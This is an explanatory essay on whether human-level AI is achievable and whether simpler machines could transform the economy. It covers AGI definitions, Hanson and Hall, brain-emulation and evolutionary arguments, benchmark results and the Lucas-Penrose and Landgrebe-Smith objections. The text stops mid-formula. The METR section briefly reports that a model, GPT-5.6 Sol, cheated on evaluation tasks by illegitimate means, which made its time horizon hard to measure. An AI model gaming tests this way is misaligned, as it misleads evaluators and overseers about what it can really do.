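# Is human-level artificial intelligence achievable, and could simpler, insect-like machines transform the economy without it?

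## The two questions and the terms they turn on

Human-level artificial intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do, or learn to do, about the full range of mental work that people can do. Most software falls far short of this. A spam filter, for example, is a narrow system, meaning that it is competent at a fixed set of tasks and cannot take up new ones until somebody redesigns or retrains it. Insect-like machines are simpler still. They follow a few fixed rules linking what they sense to what they do, with little memory and no general reasoning, and they usually come in many copies. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns when it bumps into a chair leg is a rough example.

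People often conflate two questions about AI. The first is whether anyone can build human-level AI. The second is whether an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution requires human-level AI, or whether large numbers of narrow or insect-like machines could cause the change on their own. Both questions are decades old. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, described a split over jobs between people who thought AI was one more kind of automation and people who expected it to reduce the need for human work.

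Answering one question does not settle the other. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that human-level machines are achievable, perhaps within a century, and expects them to bring the next great acceleration in economic growth. J. Storrs Hall, in an essay for the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, also expects machines to reach every human capability, but to start taking over whole classes of jobs well before then. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, holds a milder form of Hall's view and predicts "broad societal impact before AGI" in its Charter.

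| | The economic shift requires human-level AI | The economic shift can come without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is achievable | Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum | Hall, for the Foresight Institute; more weakly, OpenAI |
| Human-level AI is not achievable | No well-known holder; on this view the shift never comes | Open to sceptics such as Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, though their arguments do not require it |

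The bottom row has few entries because the best-known sceptics, the philosopher Dreyfus and the mathematician Penrose, argued about minds and computation, and their views are compatible with either economic answer. Hanson's place in the table needs a qualification. He argues that human-level machines would be enough to set off much faster growth, and that a breakthrough confined to one sector would not. This leaves open the possibility that machines less capable than humans but useful in every sector would be enough.

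### What would count as human-level

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, with what he called the employment test. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute reproduces the passage and his sample of 22 jobs, which includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. He drew the sample from an American job bank that listed more than 1,500 jobs, according to his Stanford lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too hard. He replied by asking what else they thought "human-level"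 meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

*What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that Nilsson later refined the test to count the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone has automated it. Many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. Machines could therefore in principle pass the employment test while employment statistics hardly changed. The post ranks the test as harder than three others: the Turing test, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and earning a university degree. It also acknowledges that the test is a little unfair, since no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs.

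As stated, the test measures only the fraction of jobs that machines can do, so one versatile machine and 1,500 specialised ones could get the same score. MIRI calls a bundle of the best narrow programs, superhuman at a few things and terrible at most, "Kludge AI". It denies that such a bundle would be general, because the bundle might not be able to apply what it learned in one field to another. Nilsson addressed this problem with a second proposal, that researchers stop pursuing automation through special-purpose systems and build general-purpose, "educable" ones that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, much as a new employee does. He still saw a use for specialised programs, and *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) had already predicted general programs that would use them as tools, as humans do.

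A rival definition starts from the person and ignores the job. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a machine as AGI if it can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. It yields ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100:

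- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
- on-the-spot reasoning and working memory;
- storing new long-term memories, and retrieving old ones;
- vision, hearing and speed.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, so they had to relearn the context of a job each time somebody used them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such a failure, because a machine that scored 90 but couldn't store memories would in effect have amnesia. Their website lists scores for only these two models, and stronger ones have come out since.

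*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, concludes that systems with such a jagged profile do not meet the definition, however strong their best abilities, because it requires parity across all the abilities. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify whether it is enough for a machine to perform when somebody prompts it.

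OpenAI's Charter avoids this gap by including autonomy in its definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the employment test in one respect, because Nilsson required only acceptable work, while OpenAI requires systems to outperform humans. It may be looser in another, because it covers only "most" work, and the Charter doesn't specify whether that is measured by hours, wages or number of occupations.

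A machine could meet one of these definitions without meeting another. Suppose a machine without a body scores the full 100 points. It is AGI by the cognitive definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills and touch. It could presumably do some of Nilsson's 22 jobs, such as proofreading, writing programs and examining accounts, but it could not wash dishes, clean hotel rooms, repair small engines or pack boxes. At least eight of the 22 are manual jobs like these, so it could do less than two-thirds of the list. Whether it met OpenAI's definition would depend on how much of an economy's value comes from desk work.

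A technology can also be very profitable without being generally intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. They describe their subject as human-level AI, "not economy-level AI", and use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

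These differences became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the 2025 cognitive definition, credited Astra with meeting one or two of the ten criteria on a list of his own (Business Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

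Astra's test results are equally hard to combine into a single verdict. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports results from two tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which remove that memory. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, it scored 41.4%. Neither test measures AGI under any of the definitions above. But a system that can nearly master unfamiliar games while failing most of the office workflows it is given will look more like AGI to someone who cares about learning than to an employer.

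### Hall's ladder

For the argument about simpler machines, levels below human ability are more useful than a definition of human-level AI. Hall's essay for the Foresight Institute describes such levels and gives them mock species names. *Robo insectis* covers rote devices with hand-coded skills, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, industrial robots, automated call-centre systems and dictation programs. *Robo habilis*, at the level of Rosie, the robot housemaid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, could hold a service job in the real world but could not do rocket science. *Robo sapiens* could do anything a human can, including rocket science and corporate management. The highest level, *Robo googolis*, is a team of the best *sapiens* machines linked together and running at high speed, about as capable as the company Google.

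*Robo insectis* is a wider class than insect-like machines. It includes dictation programs, which are much more complex than a few reflexes but, like the Roomba, do only one thing. Arguments about swarms of cheap machines tend to confuse two kinds of simplicity. A thermostat is simple in mechanism, while a large language model that a firm uses only to sort its incoming post is simple in role but enormously complicated inside. If a million copies of that model changed the economy, we would learn little from that about what a million thermostats could do.

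The ladder also assumes that machines will be able to do a housemaid's work before a scientist's. Hall had doubts about this. Computing power was improving at the pace of Moore's law and robot bodies were not, so he thought there might be a "strange period" in which computers replace office workers while manual workers remain cheaper than a capable humanoid robot. That looks like a good guess. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that OpenAI credits Astra with 98% on a set of expert-level mathematics problems, but Astra does no housework, so it doesn't fit on any single rung.

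### Three kinds of economic shift

"A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution" can mean the loss of whole occupations, a large one-off rise in output, or a lasting jump in the growth rate. The Industrial Revolution brought all three, which is probably why people rarely specify which they mean.

Hanson's figures in IEEE Spectrum show how much the choice matters. World output doubles about every 15 years, which means it grows by a little under 5% a year. If machines doubled output once and growth then returned to its usual pace, the world would be much richer, and would stay about 15 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Hanson means a much larger change, a jump in the growth rate itself. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, so the move to industry made growth about 60 times as fast. The earlier move from hunting to farming had made it about 250 times as fast.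 He infers that after a similar jump the economy would double every week to every month, though his own multiples, applied to 15 years, give about three weeks to three months. Even at a doubling every three months, output would grow sixteenfold in a year.

Most inventions don't change the economy's basic growth rate. Hanson counts computers and plastics among the innovations that happened within an era of growth and left its basic rate unchanged, though many people lost their jobs to them. Evidence that machines are eliminating an occupation is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to accelerate. Hall and Hanson may also disagree less than the table suggests, since Hall is writing about jobs and Hanson about growth rates.

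How workers fare depends on two opposite effects of machines. A machine substitutes for labour when it takes over a task, and complements labour when it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Hanson's example is the mass-produced car of the 1920s. Machines did most of the assembly and turned out so many cars that a good design became worth far more. Pay rose for designers and machinists, and fell for saddle makers and stable hands, whose work the car made unnecessary.

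Hanson judged in 2008 that complementarity had so far outweighed substitution, and Hall agrees for machines up to *Robo insectis*. Neither assumes that this must continue. Hanson fears that machines could match people at a vast number of tasks almost simultaneously. Hall thinks human ability is too spread out for that, and expects the progression from *habilis* to *sapiens* to take at least a decade, maybe two.

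Another piece for the Foresight Institute offers some comfort based on Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one, provided that their relative strengths differ. It suggests building robots whose minds are unlike ours, so that those strengths keep differing. But the law guarantees only that some trade is worth making, not that people will earn a wage they can live on, and Hanson expects wages to fall below that level if machines end up doing every task.

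### Insect-sized workers with human minds

Hanson's article also discusses insect-sized workers, which are easy to confuse with the simpler, insect-like machines that might transform the economy. The magazine's strapline describes "brainy bugbots" packed into skyscrapers by the billion. Hanson calculates, in what he admits is a crude estimate, that workers a few millimetres tall could live at "insectlike urban densities", each renting a few cubic centimetres of space.

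But these workers are people, or at least copies of people. Hanson is describing whole brain emulation, in which technicians scan a particular human brain in fine detail, model how each part of each neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer, which should then behave as that brain would. The workers' small bodies save space and move fast enough for minds that run faster than ours. The workers gossip, fall in love, make art, commit crimes and worry about the rent. On Hall's ladder they are *Robo sapiens*, and Hanson's forecast of explosive growth depends on their ability to do most of the mental work that humans do.

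An insect-like machine has none of that. Engineers can often describe one completely as a finite-state machine, an abstract device with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state and the action for each input. It need not be small. A robot vacuum cleaner is about a hundred times as wide as one of Hanson's workers but could not do that worker's job.

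## The case that human-level machine intelligence is achievable

People who think human-level AI is achievable usually argue from the brain, from evolution, or from what trained computer systems can already do. The first two arguments are older than today's AI systems and are meant to show only that such a machine is possible. Test results from trained systems bear on the more practical question of whether current engineering methods are getting close to one.

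### The argument from the brain

If the brain is a physical mechanism, a good enough working model of it should do what the brain does. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets this idea out as an argument with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, as the parts of the heart seem to. The emulation, of the kind Hanson describes, only has to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour. A system counts as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a less demanding standard than doing all the mental work that people can do. "Before long" means within centuries,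 and a defeater is anything that keeps people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. These definitions make the conclusion fairly modest. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Critics have attacked every premise. Penrose and Dreyfus argued that no computational machine can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need a conventional computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, which doesn't rule out machines that work more like networks of neurons. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation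 could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That seems fair, at least for the economic question, because a firm buys a machine for what it does.

Chalmers can't set aside the possibility that something nonphysical in the mind steers the brain, because a physical model would then get the behaviour wrong. He is sympathetic to the idea, since he favours some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for a nonphysical influence that engineers could not copy. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

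The premise about capacity is weaker than it looks. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that a brain consists of physical processes, which a computer can simulate as closely as anyone likes. That makes emulation possible in principle, but no existing computer could come close to simulating every particle in a brain. A practical emulation has to leave out most of the physics, and nobody knows how much it can leave out and still reproduce the brain's behaviour.

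### From a fly's wiring to a working brain

The best evidence on that point comes from the fruit fly. In 2020 researchers published a partial map of its brain with over 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other (reported in Pipkin, *Mapping the mind of a fly*, 2020). In 2024 *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presented a map of the whole brain, which has roughly 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. With that brain a fly can see, smell, walk, fly, find its way over distances and form long-term memories.

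The map describes the brain of a single seven-day-old female fly. Software traced her neurons through electron microscope images, and a community of proofreaders corrected the tracing. The completed version has 139,255 neurons and 2,701,601 connections, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. It has far fewer connections than synapses because two connected neurons often share several synapses and the count excludes the weakest connections.

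A wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain, much as a circuit diagram without component values isn't enough to predict what the circuit will do. The diagram shows which neurons connect to which, but not how quickly each neuron recovers after firing, how hormones and other chemicals change the activity of whole regions, or how the connections change when the fly learns. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that does everything the worm does.

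Simulations based on the fly map have still done surprisingly well. In 2024 a team led by the neuroscientist Philip Shiu built a model in which every neuron in the map followed the same crude rule, adding up incoming signals and firing when they reached a threshold. When the team switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons take part. The model also identified a circuit for grooming the antennae. But it reproduced only parts of a few reflexes. It had no body, no hunger and no ability to learn, and its neurons stayed silent until the researchers stimulated them.

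In 2025 other teams extended the fly map to the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. The same year, the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of activity in many of its neurons. Such recordings provide some of the information missing from a wiring diagram alone.

This suggests that a model can ignore most of the physics and still get some behaviour right, which lends some support to Chalmers's argument. But it gives little reason to expect an emulation of a human brain soon, because a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and researchers don't yet have a complete emulation of the fly.

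### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument has two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do so, people can produce AI before long. It doesn't require anyone to understand the brain. Engineers can plan, whereas evolution works by variation and selection without foresight, so engineers should be able to reach the same result much faster. Chalmers strengthens the first premise by specifying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to rule out divine help or outrageous luck.

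On the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accused Chalmers of blurring the differences between natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. Chalmers had suggested in a talk that engineers might evolve intelligent programs inside a simulated environment, and evolution's success in nature does not guarantee success there. This complaint about one method is reasonable, but it weakens the general argument less, because Chalmers also allows for other routes, including brain emulation and machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data and experience.

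A more serious objection is that humans could only have found themselves in a lineage that evolved intelligence. Whether intelligence evolves on one Earth-like planet in ten or one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did, so we can't tell which rate is right from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in a 2012 paper, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises.

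The objection is easy to state in terms of probability. Let E be the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, H the hypothesis that it needs extraordinary luck, and O the observation that it evolved here. Then

P(E|O) / P(H|O) = [P(E) / P(H)] × [P(O|E) / P(O|H)]

If the universe is large enough to contain some observers whether E or H is true, then on the objector's reasoning P(O|E) and P(O|H) are both 1. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the observation doesn't change the odds. If H is true, engineers who try to repeat evolution's search might never get the luck they need.

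Shulman and Bostrom reply by pointing to other animals. Human observers had to descend from ancestors who became intelligent, but they could have existed on a planet where octopuses, crows and elephants were all stupid. Yet those animals evolved traits associated with intelligence, in separate lineages. The selection effect doesn't distort this evidence, which suggests that at least part of the evolution of intelligence is not very hard. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence also treat that existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers, which favours E. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

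That seems right, but the animals support only part of it. Octopuses and crows never developed human-level intelligence, and as far as anyone knows, the step from clever animal to human happened only once. Human observers would find that step in their past even if it was very unlikely, so it could still have been a fluke. Even then, this selection effect wouldn't weaken the argument from the brain, since people can study and copy the brain however unlikely its origin was.

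### The record of learned systems

In 2010, Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI. Since then, systems that learn from data have improved at a wide range of mental tasks, and nobody has identified a point below human level at which the improvement must stop. This suggests that continued improvement will probably reach human level. Unlike Chalmers's arguments, this one generalises from a trend, which could end. He himself warned that AI's history is a long series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment.

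It is also unclear what the trend measures. Researchers can easily score tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers can train systems on the same kind of task, so scores might rise quickly while other abilities lag behind.

#### Longer and longer tasks

One widely cited measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time that humans need. A simple form of the curve is

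p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the machine spends on them, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks that they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models improved so quickly that METR began to run out of hard tasks. Testers need both tasks a model passes and tasks it fails to locate its limit, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in the collection METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. Lee notes in *Why it's getting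 harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the estimated horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating made the longest time horizons even harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes got its answers by illegitimate means. Its horizon is about 11 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes (METR, 2026). METR considered none of these figures robust. Even for attempts without cheating, errors in the human timings might be inflating the best models' horizons. METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors might cut the horizons by around 30%, with anything from no cut to 60% plausible.

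METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. It puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week and the doubling time for horizons at 3.6 months, according to a report from The Information that Faisal cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Astra's horizon is roughly twenty times o3's, about a year and a half later, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

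A week-long horizon does not mean that Astra can do every week-long job. Most of the tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge of a particular workplace, so METR compares the models with a newly hired contractor rather than an experienced employee. Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

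METR's update also tested judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar gap. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both kinds should be easy for a model with a horizon of a week on METR's tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces.

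He has a strong point about the level, but progress on the messier work is also fast. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months. Only a plateau on this kind of work, not just a lower score, would undermine the inference from the trend.

#### Unfamiliar games

If a machine succeeds only because its training covered similar problems, it may be a very large collection of narrow skills. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test for something more general by using unfamiliar games. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions a player takes compared with people. The test's makers set the human standard by recruiting about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

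ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% to differences in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The Standard harness, which gave the lower score, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. The treatment of memory mattered more than the amount of thinking. With its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard one.

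Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, and TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did too. The higher score is more relevant to what a machine can do at all, because a system that can remember what it was just thinking, as people can, still counts as a machine.

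The choice of harness also greatly affects other models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The developers of the Strands Agents software claim a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in their own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. If that claim holds up, Astra's near-perfect score has less to do with anything special about Astra than it first appears.

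Astra is now more efficient than ordinary people by the test's measure. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%. The average can be this low even though the test's designers say humans can solve every game, because some people fail games that others solve, and slow solutions lose points.

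This is good evidence against the view that current systems can only repeat what they have seen, but weaker evidence about ordinary work. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same result, which is not true of a sales meeting. ARC Prize itself says the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world.

#### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, tests depth in one subject. Each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. Epoch has since corrected the set, which now has 43 problems, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved 98% of the corrected version.

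Few professional mathematicians could come near that across so many specialities. But somebody else chose the problems and already knew that each had an answer. A mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth years of effort, and to recognise an interesting result without being told it is one. Both tasks require judgement, and METR's November results suggest that this is where models are weakest.

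### The claim that it has already arrived

Some researchers think human-level machine intelligence is achievable because it already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics whose fields span philosophy, computer science and linguistics, made this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* seven months before Astra's release. They write that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

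Chen and colleagues derive their standard from the 1950 Turing test. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test in March 2025, when judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real people. Chen and colleagues add evidence of expert-level performance in many subjects. They assume that humans have general intelligence, and point out that it comes in degrees. By their standard, a machine doesn't have to be able to do everything, since no person can. They also complain about sceptics who raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

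One reply is that similar outputs are poor evidence of similar minds, because engineers built language models to predict text, while human intelligence arose differently. That difference may matter a great deal for whether the machines understand anything. It matters less here because the economic effects depend on behaviour, which is also why Chalmers could set Searle's objection aside.

The choice of definition matters more. If the standard is broad, flexible competence in conversation and in answering expert questions, Chen and colleagues have a strong case, and Astra makes it stronger. Their case fails for the models of that period under the 2025 cognitive definition, as GPT-5's score showed, and Nilsson's employment test is even further from being met.

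ARC Prize defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described Astra as "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published with the model. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. That fits its definition, because matching people's efficiency in closed games falls well short of being able to learn every skill a human can.

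Much of the remaining disagreement is about which humans to compare the machines with. Chalmers's standard is the average human. Most adults could not design an AI evaluation that METR's staff would find useful, so by that standard it matters little that Astra's generation of models can't either. The failure matters much more if the standard is the full range of mental work that people can do or learn to do, because some people design such evaluations every day and their employers cannot yet hand that work over to the models.

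## The case that it is not achievable, or not by present methods

Some sceptics claim that no machine could match human intelligence. Others think that "general intelligence" is a confused idea, so engineers who pursue it have no definite target. Some well-known AI researchers expect human-level machines eventually but deny that today's language models will lead to them. These claims need different evidence. Test scores can't refute a theorem, though they can show that someone has misapplied it. They are much more direct evidence for or against claims about current methods.

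### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that the human mind is not a computer. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, for any consistent system S that can prove a moderate amount of arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

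The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out what Lucas built on this. In steps, it runs:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a definite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so its outputs correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce.
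3. A human can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the human mind is not that machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine, but this would make a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas therefore claimed to have a method for refuting any particular machine proposed as a model of the mind.

Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. His version, quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, supposes that a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can know by reasoning. She knows her reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, which contradicts the supposition that F captures all her reasoning.

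The standard reply is that both versions assume humans are consistent. A Gödel sentence is true only if its system is consistent, and in classical logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence. The mathematician can establish that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, but S can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that she is consistent herself. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she cannot prove hers either.

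Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People drop a contradiction when they notice it, and they don't believe everything as a result, whereas an inconsistent classical system can prove any statement. But a machine could use a logic that stops contradictions from spreading, or its contradictions could lie too deep to affect most of its conclusions. Lucas also pointed out that mathematicians can sometimes prove a system consistent from outside, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary number theory, though he noted that the outside assumptions must then be consistent too. It is also hard to see how people could prove their own consistency from outside.

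The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different problem in 1967. Constructing a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system well, and if the mind is a formal system, it may be far too complicated for humans to understand that well. Humans could then be machines that cannot write down their own Gödel sentences. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, which assumes that they are able to do it.

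Language models make Lucas's position look weaker still. They contradict themselves without endorsing every statement, and they often withdraw a mistake when a user points it out. The underlying program follows exact rules, but those rules produce plausible text rather than guaranteed theorems. A fallible machine like this can assert a Gödel sentence as readily as a fallible person can.

Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would matter little for the economic question. He claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect, and none of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's employment test requires people to recognise the Gödel sentence of their own mind.

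### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue, without relying on Gödel, that human-level AI is impossible. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, starts from the claim that a computer can only run mathematical models. To match human intelligence, it would need an adequate model of what produces that intelligence, which is the brain and body in their environment. They argue that this is a complex system: its parts and their interactions keep changing, it depends on its history and surroundings, and no fixed set of variables describes it. Physicists can model the solar system accurately because these features are too slight there to cause trouble. Nobody has such a model of a mind, and Landgrebe and Smith think that nobody can.

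An exact model of a particular person's mind is probably out of reach, but the claim that a machine needs one is weak. Evolution produced intelligent animals without a model of anything, and chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating a grandmaster's brain. Similarly, an accountant who replaces a retiring one only has to do the accounts well, not predict what her predecessor would have said in every conversation.

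Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a trained neural network is also a mathematical model, fitted to past data, while people keep producing situations unlike any in the data. This is a better argument, and it suggests that machines will fail when circumstances change, as they often do. But people also learn from the past and fail in new circumstances, so Landgrebe and Smith need to show that machines must fail much more often. We have to test machines to find out how much more often they fail, because we can't work it out by mathematics alone.

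In a 2019 paper, the two argued that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality. Others have since tested this claim, at least partly. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test counts against it, though those conversations lasted only about five minutes and "full generality" demands much more. The strict claim has not been refuted, but ordinary conversation proved much easier for machines than their theory suggested.

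### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation. They claim to prove that engineers nevertheless can't produce it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. A problem is intractable, in their sense, if the resources it demands grow astronomically as the problem gets larger.

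The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real one. She can draw unlimited examples of situations paired with human behaviour, free of errors, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She wants a program A, no longer than some fixed size, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

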